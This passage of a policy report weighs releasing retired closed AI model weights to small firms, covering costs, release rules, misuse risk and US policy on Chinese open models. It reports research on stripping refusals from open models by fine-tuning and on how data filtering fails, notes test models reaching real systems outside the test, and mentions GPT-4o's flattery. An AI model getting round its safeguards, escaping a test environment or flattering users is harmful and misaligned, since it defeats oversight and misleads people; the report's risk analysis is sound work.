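Releasing GPT-5.1 would have been more useful. In February 2026 it was roughly level with Kimi K2.5, the best open model in Epoch's data. An American firm with a policy against Chinese models such as Kimi would have gained a model that scored about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b.

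### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models without publishing them. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every model the company has released publicly and any that it uses significantly internally. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the promise as lasting "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

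A small firm can't run a retired model just because its developer has preserved it. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, customers still had to switch their software to another model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date. "Available" could mean through a paid service rather than as a download.

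The promise to keep old weights does leave a company able to publish them later, restart the service or give a customer a copy, which it could not do if it had deleted them.

### Who would still gain from an older model?

The case for releasing older models is strongest for firms that have already built a product on one. Such a firm has written instructions for that model, tested its answers and perhaps obtained a regulator's or client's approval. Switching to a better model may still break the product, for example because the new model formats its answers differently or refuses requests that the old one accepted. Even a company the size of DoorDash might need up to six months to replace one deeply embedded model.

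Whether the weights would save a small firm money depends on who runs them. Suppose moving to a new model takes one engineer three months at $12,000 a month, a one-time cost of $36,000. If the old model needs two to eight processors, each at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, hosting it costs $3,650 to $14,600 a month. The total hosting bill would exceed the cost of the move after about two and a half to ten months.

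An inference provider could change that by hosting the model for many customers. If 100 firms shared the eight-processor machine, each would pay $146 a month before the provider's profit. But this works only if enough firms want the same old model, and a developer has less reason to retire a model that so many customers want.

If a firm fine-tuned a closed model through an API, publishing the original weights wouldn't give it back its fine-tuned version. The firm would have to repeat the fine-tuning or persuade the developer to hand over the changes too.

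The second group that might gain is firms in fields where open models are weak. Claude Fable 5 is already an older model, because Anthropic has replaced it with versions 5.1 and 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on the overall index that Raschka uses, but Fable 5 was far ahead of Kimi on the tax accountants' exam in the Japanese finance tests described earlier. A small company that makes software for Japanese accountants might gain a lot from Fable 5's weights, if it could afford to run them. But a good search system might provide much of the same benefit, since web search closed most of the overall gap between the two models in those tests.

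A software company would gain less. On DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, according to 凤凰网. Publishing Claude's weights would therefore add almost nothing in ability. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Claude cost $13.41, but those are prices to customers, so publishing Claude's weights would probably reduce the difference.

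Coding and science tests don't measure the warmth and creativity that supporters of GPT-4o attribute to it. A company that sells interactive fiction or language practice might reasonably prefer an older model that its customers like. It could also fine-tune a newer open model to imitate the older one's style, but it would need permission to train on the old model's outputs, and OpenAI's terms restrict that use.

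Older models could also serve as insurance against Chinese laboratories becoming less open. Their weights are worth little today because those laboratories publish strong models so quickly. If the laboratories started to hold back their best work and open models fell 18 months behind closed ones, a closed model published at one year old would lead the open models for about six months. A promise to publish older models could then help newcomers a great deal, though it would have done little for them in 2026.

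Publishing a retired model would cost the developer some sales, even though the model no longer earns anything directly. When a service closes, many of its customers move to the developer's newer models, and some would stop paying if they could keep the old one. These lost sales also count in the release inequality described earlier.

### What stands in the way?

Laboratories have said more about why they retire models than about why they don't publish them afterwards. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. OpenAI cited low use of GPT-4o. These reasons for closing a service don't apply to publishing a file that other people would run. Dario Amodei's safety objections to open weights are more relevant, but they concern capable models in general. The other likely obstacles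 are inferred from how companies build and run their models.

An old model may share parts with a current one. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base, and a closed laboratory may also improve one base model over several releases. Publishing the old version would then give competitors a large part of the new one. Even if the two versions share no weights, the old model's files would reveal its size and design, which the developer may still be using.

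Releasing an older model may cause legal trouble because of its training data. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of the text they learned from, including copyrighted work or private details. A developer that runs a closed service can filter the answers or block a request after a complaint, but it can't do either when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Laboratories that publish models accept the same risk, but they can choose and clean the data with publication in mind, which the builders of a closed model may not have done.

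A closed model may also depend on private software. Grok 2.5 runs on SGLang, a free program for serving models, so outsiders could start it without xAI's help. A model built for a company's own servers might need months of work before it ran well anywhere else, and the company would have to assign engineers to a product that no longer earns money. Releasing only the text weights, as the #keep4o campaigners propose, would reduce this work because nobody would have to adapt the image and voice systems.

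An older model may also have known faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. If the final version still does this to some degree, publishing it would make the fault permanent. *Save GPT-4o* describes the model as a source of comfort and a friend, and further training to make it less agreeable could remove some of the warmth its supporters want to keep. This hardly matters to a firm that uses the model to sort invoices, but a firm that offers it to lonely or distressed customers would be taking on a serious responsibility.

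### Rules for releasing older models

There are several ways to turn occasional releases into something firms can plan around. They suit different firms, and one doesn't require publication.

| Rule | What outsiders get | Who benefits most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Weights a set time after launch | Firms starting new products, if the delay is short | Short delays cost the developer the most sales |
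| Release on retirement | Weights when the service ends | Firms with products built on the model | The developer chooses the date |
| Escrow | Weights after an agreed event, such as bankruptcy | Firms that need one version for many years | Usually covers only customers with a contract |
| Longer API support | Continued access, without weights | Firms with low traffic | The developer still controls the price |

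A fixed delay is easy to understand and check if the rule says when it starts. Counting from the first public sale would stop a developer from restarting the delay with each minor update. Choosing the length is harder. With today's lag, a one-year delay would rarely give newcomers a better model than they can already download. A three-month delay often would, but many customers might still be paying for the model then. Meta accepted roughly a two-month delay for Muse Spark Open, with a licence that restricts large hosts. xAI's looser promise of "about six months" for Grok 3 shows that a release date gives little assurance when nobody can enforce it.

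The petition *Open-Source Legacy ChatGPT models* proposes openly releasing each model from GPT-3 onwards when it is retired, which would eventually include GPT-5. This would give existing users a copy just when they need one. But a developer could avoid the duty by keeping an old model on sale at a very high price. The rule would also need to define retirement, since a model can leave a consumer app and an API on different dates. For example, the petition lists 17 February 2026 as the end date for "gpt-4o-latest", four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

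Under escrow, an independent company holds a copy of the weights and hands it over if an agreed event occurs. Businesses already use similar contracts for the source code of important software. Escrow could cover the developer going out of business, which Anthropic's promise does not. The copy would have to include the serving software and instructions, and the escrow company should test that it runs. Because only the contract's beneficiaries would receive the weights, the developer would reveal less to competitors than by publishing them. A small firm probably couldn't negotiate such a contract alone, but a trade association might do it for a whole industry.

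Longer API support is simpler for most small firms, because they wouldn't have to change suppliers or find a machine to run the model. If each retired model needed just one eight-processor server at $14,600 a month, keeping 20 models available would cost the developer about $3.5 million a year, before staff. Developers could recover some of this by charging the remaining customers more, with plenty of notice. A firm with an ordinary customer-service product would probably benefit more from two extra years of access than from weights it had to pay someone to host. A hospital that needs the same validated version for ten years would need the weights, or an escrow contract that guaranteed it could get them.

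## What harm can released weights do, and does age reduce it?

Once a laboratory releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back from anyone who downloads them, whether a hospital or a criminal. Age usually reduces the harm that a release adds, because by the time a laboratory retires a model, people can often download others about as capable. But the old model can still do everything it could at launch, and newer software may make it more useful to an attacker. The launch date is only a rough guide to what a model can do and what is already public, so the laboratory has to check both.

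### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can suspend a customer, block a type of request or shut the model down. It loses these powers once other people have the weights. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still post it elsewhere.

Developers also can't see how people use a downloaded model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that monitoring depends partly on where the model runs. Nobody outside can monitor a model on a private computer, but an inference provider knows which models it is running and could work with the developer to detect abuse. Most small firms would rent open-weight models from such providers, so their use would be easier to monitor than that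 of a criminal with a private server.

The developer cannot make every firm replace a faulty copy. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Finally, people with the weights can train away a model's safeguards. Developers teach most models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the weights, which users can then adjust again. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while it kept its ability on general tests. They work for OpenAI, which made the model, and ran the experiment before its release to find out what an attacker could achieve.

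Further training can also remove safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the best methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working after the model was trained on harmless text from Wikipedia. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, especially if the public will use the product.

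### How much harm does a release add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk. A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search turns up the same information. They propose six steps for assessing each kind of misuse and work through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
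|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or states use AI to search for flaws they can exploit | Individuals and online groups make images without the person's consent |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools existed, and one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 images |
| 3. List existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove images, and a charity coordinates removals |
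| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None known in early 2024 | Open models made it easy for non-experts to target a particular person, with documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first | Difficult, because many image models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to tools and invest in using them | Released models stay in use whatever future models do |
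| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the same steps and found six of them incomplete. They say those six didn't show an increase in risk from open models, but they don't say the studies were wrong.

As its creators acknowledge, the framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

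Its conclusions can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models didn't give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. A year later, as O'Brien and colleagues note, Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make biological weapons. The entry for software flaws is also out of date, because attackers now use cheap open models in real break-ins.

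### When small increases add up

Several releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and together increase risk by a large amount. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability, experts consider 60 dangerous, and a laboratory may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already public. Seven releases in a row could each add 3 points and bring the score to 61. At one release every two months, that would take 14 months.

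Bengio and colleagues make this objection. So do Wallace and colleagues, although they relied on marginal risk to justify releasing gpt-oss. Both groups say that developers should also consider absolute risk, or what people could do with the model whether or not similar models exist. In the example, a rule against publishing anything above 60 would have stopped the seventh release.

When a single company is deciding whether to release a model, it can often argue correctly that withholding it would achieve nothing because an almost equal one is free to download. The argument is less convincing when several companies use it, because each release gives the next company a reason to release a slightly more capable model. Assessing marginal risk can therefore show whether one company's restraint would help on its own, but not how capable open models as a group should become.

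The estimated risk of an open model also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed o3 model, partly on the grounds that attackers could trick o3 into helping them. Kapoor and colleagues stress that closed models' safeguards fail, but OpenAI could improve o3's safeguards or withdraw the model. An open model that only equals a closed one can still add risk, because it will remain available after the closed one is withdrawn.

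### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, whereas most developers had tested the safety of the version they were about to publish. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the resources to train a similar model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training software, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

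Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model's ability in biology is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers compared the modified models with o3, which was below that level, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The extra training helped in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access.

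After extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, though usually by a small margin. The difference was clearest on a new test based on 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were unavailable online, where gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models even before the extra training.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its scores on professional-level puzzles hardly changed and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Repeated attempts helped a little, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would probably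 attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions of gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the training sets were small and the software around the model was simple, so a well-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Some of the cybersecurity results were also too noisy to separate one model from another. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it published enough detail for others to criticise the method.

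The cybersecurity result was also likely to become outdated soon. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early. Developers of coding agents have been working hard to fix these faults, so a later model could be much better at hacking without being trained for it.

### Removing dangerous material before training

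An attacker can't get knowledge from a model that never learned it just by removing the model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of words linked to dangerous biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which covered about 92% of the main training set.
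2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those that it judged to contain unwanted knowledge.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out every document the word search flagged. Running both stages took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost $7,200 at $2.50 per processor per hour.

The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. Restoring the missing knowledge through further training was also difficult. Earlier safeguards, which were added to finished models, usually failed within a few hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

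This is a big improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't a lot of training. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $136 at $4 an hour each. An attacker may find it harder to get the text than to pay for the training. The data and tests used in the experiment cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make and were designed to be fairly harmless. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

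Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous knowledge in a document that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard made this harder, but no combination they tried withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. Supplying documents may be of limited benefit to an attacker, since a person who has found the right document can also read it.

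How thoroughly a developer filters also seems to matter. OpenAI had used about half as much data from several biology collections for gpt-oss as for its closed o4-mini model. The two scored about the same on biology tests after OpenAI removed their refusals. Halving the amount of a subject in the training data evidently doesn't halve what a model learns about it. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant text, though from far smaller models than today's leading ones. (Muse Spark Open has 118 times as many parameters.)

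The filter may remove some knowledge that specialised firms, such as vaccine companies, need. A firm could supply its own papers through retrieval, since filtered models can use documents they are given, but the model might still reason about them less well than one trained on the subject.

The method can do little for models that laboratories have already retired, because a developer has to filter the data before training and would need to train a new model to add this protection.

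### Attacks with automated tools and cheap open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents ranging from service outages to break-ins. The attackers combined software made for authorised security testing with either what the NCSC calls "cheap, capable open models" or access to closed models from illegal resellers.

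The software works like the harness of a coding agent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC finds these systems search faster and more thoroughly than human attackers without them, and cost little to run at scale. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

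The NCSC also says that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. These attacks leave many traces because the program tries every way in it can find, though future versions might be stealthier. This is reassuring for companies with a security team, but a ten-person firm may struggle even with basic security. Some small firms that save money with open models may therefore also face more attacks because those models are available.

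The announcement is good evidence that criminals find open models useful, but it doesn't show how much risk those models add. The NCSC mentions open models and illegally resold closed ones together, and neither news report gives a figure for either. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have used a closed one, but they would have paid more, and its developer could have detected them and closed their accounts.

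The finding still weakens two parts of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 analysis. They knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, believes defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated system makes a mistake, while a defender's system might shut down a hospital's network by mistake.

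### What researchers and defenders gain

Each of the properties that makes released weights hard to control is also useful to somebody.

| Property | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | A dangerous model stays available | Researchers can repeat an experiment years later |
| The developer can't watch every user | It can't detect much of the misuse | A hospital or security team can keep sensitive data private |
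| The developer can't change every copy | Known faults persist | A firm can keep the exact version it has tested |
| Users can retrain the model | They can remove its safeguards | They can correct its faults or study attacks it would otherwise refuse to discuss |

Researchers need weights for much of the work that makes models safer. With an open model, they can look inside to see how it represents a subject, change the model and measure the effect. For *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to produce the list of words for their filter and adapted another open model to judge the documents. They published their own models so that others could test the method.

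When a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can check earlier research that used it. Kapoor and colleagues list this among the problems that open weights solve, and it is one of the better reasons to publish older models in particular. A scientist who wants to repeat a study of GPT-4o needs GPT-4o itself, even if newer models score higher.

A laboratory could meet part of this need without publishing the weights by giving approved researchers access to a retired model on its own computers and withdrawing access if somebody misused the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a related approach called staged release, in which a developer gives a model to gradually larger groups and looks for problems before making it public. Neither arrangement gives researchers complete independence, since the developer would still decide who gets access.

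Security teams benefit from AI too. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Because Big Sleep is Google's own system, this shows that AI can help defenders but not that they need open weights. Open models are most useful to defenders who can't send their code or records to another company, or can't afford to run constant searches with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit because they have better access to their own systems. The autumn attacks suggest that many organisations haven't used that advantage.

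### Is an older model safer?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to almost everyone. Governments and companies can use that time to see what is coming and prepare. Delaying a model's publication helps preserve this time, but only to a limited extent.

Releasing a model's weights shortens defenders' warning by the number of months the model would be ahead of other open models. That lead equals the capability lag minus the model's age at release. The table compares lags of four and seven months; seven is the top of the British government institute's range for cybersecurity.

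| Age at release | Warning time lost with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month |
| 12 months | none | none |

If a laboratory releases weights earlier to give new products a head start, defenders therefore have that much less time to prepare. Firms whose products already depend on a retired model don't need that model to be ahead of its competitors, so a late release can help them with little harm to security.

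Warning time only helps if people use it. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers had issued security patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin. The warning time seems to have helped, but the attacks the NCSC has described since then used weaknesses that organisations could have fixed long before.

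Preparing for biological threats is likely to take longer. A few extra months might be enough to patch a website but would add little to a national vaccine stockpile. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, networks that detect outbreaks early and stockpiles of vaccines. They found little evidence of how well such measures would work against threats made worse by AI. Funding for resilience of all kinds is also small compared with spending on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting society from AI risks, while private companies invested $33.9 billion in generative AI in 2024.

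A model that was dangerous at launch does not become safe to release just because it is old. If Claude Opus 4 could have helped a novice make a weapon in 2025, it can still do so. Releasing it might be safer now only if defences have improved or people can already download equally dangerous models, and its age alone does not establish either.

A match in overall ability is also weak evidence that a release would add little risk. Open models trail by only a few months on general measures but are much further behind in scientific work, as the Terminal-Bench-Science scores showed. A closed model could therefore match newer open models overall and still be unusually good at laboratory science. Releasing such a model would help biotechnology firms most, and would also add the most risk.

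Old models are good enough to cause some kinds of harm. The fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues describe were made with models that were released by early 2024 and need little computing power. Better models have appeared since, but the older ones are no less harmful to victims.

Tools can also make an old model more capable than it was at release. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a hacker conference in November that models such as DeepSeek's had worked well enough for many attackers. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he said. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and the system found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

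This seems to conflict with OpenAI's study, in which no additional method, including better ways of choosing the model's next action, raised the model's hacking scores by more than four points. The targets may explain much of the difference, because professional hacking puzzles are meant to be hard, while many real organisations leave well-known flaws unrepaired. OpenAI's tools were also basic, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that other research had got better results with more elaborate ones.

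In the finance tests described earlier, better tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score without any change to its weights, though they didn't help every model. A safety test from a model's launch may therefore underestimate what the model can do with better tools two years later. Before publishing an older model, a laboratory should test it again with the best tools available and with its safeguards removed.

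### GPT-4o and a frontier model from 2026

Releasing the text weights of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, would probably add very little risk. Anyone can already download more capable models, including gpt-oss-120b, and an attacker with modern tools would get better results by connecting them to one of these newer models. OpenAI also judged the much stronger o3 to be below its High level in both biology and cybersecurity.

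GPT-4o's speech and image abilities need more care, because people could use them to imitate voices and make fake pictures. Releasing only the text weights, as the #keep4o campaign requests, would avoid most of that problem. The model's tendency to flatter people is a separate concern. Apart from these risks, OpenAI seems to have kept the weights private more for commercial and legal reasons than because of possible misuse.

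Releasing a leading model from 2026 is much harder to justify. Martin reports that in security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the test, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC discussed a further advance, in which two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute has built. Nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. Sixteen months earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had both failed in far simpler networks.

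Publishing a model with that ability soon after launch would give it to attackers who now have to steal or buy access, and the developer could not cut them off. If open models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, they will probably have similar abilities by the middle of 2027 anyway, so the release would add much less risk if the developer waited until then. The model would still be as capable of breaking into systems, so the harm would depend on how many organisations had repaired theirs.

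Muse Spark Open, which Meta published about two months after its commercial launch, falls between these cases. Kimi K3, which was already open, was better at coding, but Muse Spark Open was better at using tools, a skill that automated attacks also require. Its release may therefore have added some risk.

Meta says that its tests found strong safeguards and that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. It promised to publish a full evaluation report later. The announcement doesn't describe a test like OpenAI's, in which researchers first trained the safeguards away. That test is more informative for an open-weight model, because a determined attacker would use a version with the safeguards removed.

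Waiting a year before releasing a frontier model limits the added risk only if other laboratories openly release comparable models first. If they stopped doing so, both small firms and attackers would gain far more from the release of a year-old closed model than they would now.

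## What have governments done, and what other routes exist?

The US government has supported open-weight models in principle since 2025. In the summer of 2026 it considered restricting Chinese ones but did not do so. European law exempts some open models from paperwork. China promotes its open models abroad but may stop releasing the strongest. Chinese models account for most open-weight use, so banning them would remove many of small firms' cheapest options at once. Governments and laboratories could also help small firms without publishing more weights, for example by subsidising access or guaranteeing longer notice before a model is shut down.

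### American support for open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more open-source and open-weight models, despite worries that China might benefit, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes this as a shift away from closed models and notes that China's action plan also calls for open ones. The American plan argued that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. It asked NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models, and asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to check Chinese models for censorship.

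Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models even then. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which limits what American companies may supply to a foreign company without a licence.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and a White House cybersecurity office considered an official warning about the laboratories.
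- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that an interagency committee did approve adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off. In an April 2026 memo, the White House turned its attention to distillation by Chinese firms.

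### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Between those dates, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale, covert distillation. He also said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

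The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that Bessent and other senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Each side had a commercial reason for its position, so the lobbying alone is weak evidence about the security risk.

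The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it introduced a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release. The White House also told American AI companies that the framework would not subject Chinese open-weight models to government testing, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. Chinese developers therefore face fewer demands than American developers of closed models, although American participation is voluntary.

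Restrictions could still return. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. Since the summer, though, Washington has put more pressure on the Chinese laboratories making the models than on the American companies using them. New chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation could delay Chinese releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

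American-made open models still have the president's support. Reuters' *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026), citing unnamed sources, says that Trump and Vice President JD Vance personally intervened in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive in November, because they believed that only he protected those models.

### Who signed the July letter?

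On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and 23 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urges governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, which is why early reports describe OpenAI as absent. The longest version on Microsoft's website has about 270 signatories, including SpaceX and DoorDash but not Anthropic or Airbnb.

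Most of them stand to gain from open models in some way:

| Examples of signatories | Commercial interest |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Selling chips to more customers |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Renting out computers, whichever model a customer runs |
| Fireworks AI, Together AI | Selling access to open models |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Publishing their own models |
| DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest | Using cheaper models in their products |

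Mozilla and Vercel, which publish much of the data on how people use open models, also signed. The signatories write about factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, but nearly all are technology companies or investors.

The letter OpenAI signed defends open weights in general, accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying of closed models, and doesn't mention Chinese models. A company could sign it and still ask for sanctions on Moonshot, so OpenAI's signature may not conflict with its reported lobbying, even though the two seem at odds.

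The signatories oppose restrictions and also ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. These measures would probably help a small firm with no machine-learning staff more than the absence of a ban would.

### What does the government say Chinese laboratories copied?

In September 2026 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI), and says the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched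 automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3.

Some details of the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, months after DeepSeek first published both models. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the stated period. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would not be theft. These problems don't disprove the wider accusation. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the agencies, saying in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied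 GPT systems.

The agencies' advice could also affect honest small firms. They recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, and watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. A start-up that uses a closed model to draft thousands of training examples might look similar. If the developer's software flagged it by mistake, the firm could train on deliberately worsened answers without knowing it. The firm should get the developer's permission before it starts and have people check a sample of the examples.

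If the accusations are right, better defences would probably slow the development of Chinese open models, since their developers would lose some of their training data. Weights from American laboratories, including those of slightly older models, would then be worth more to small firms.

### The House inquiry into Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash

Two committees of the US House of Representatives opened a joint inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. In July they also wrote to DoorDash. In that letter, the committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for their ability, lower cost and flexibility, and to avoid relying on a few closed providers.

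The committees published different versions of the letter's main policy sentence. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, while *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says it should "reduce" that reliance by strengthening American alternatives. The second version is closer to what the chairmen eventually recommended.

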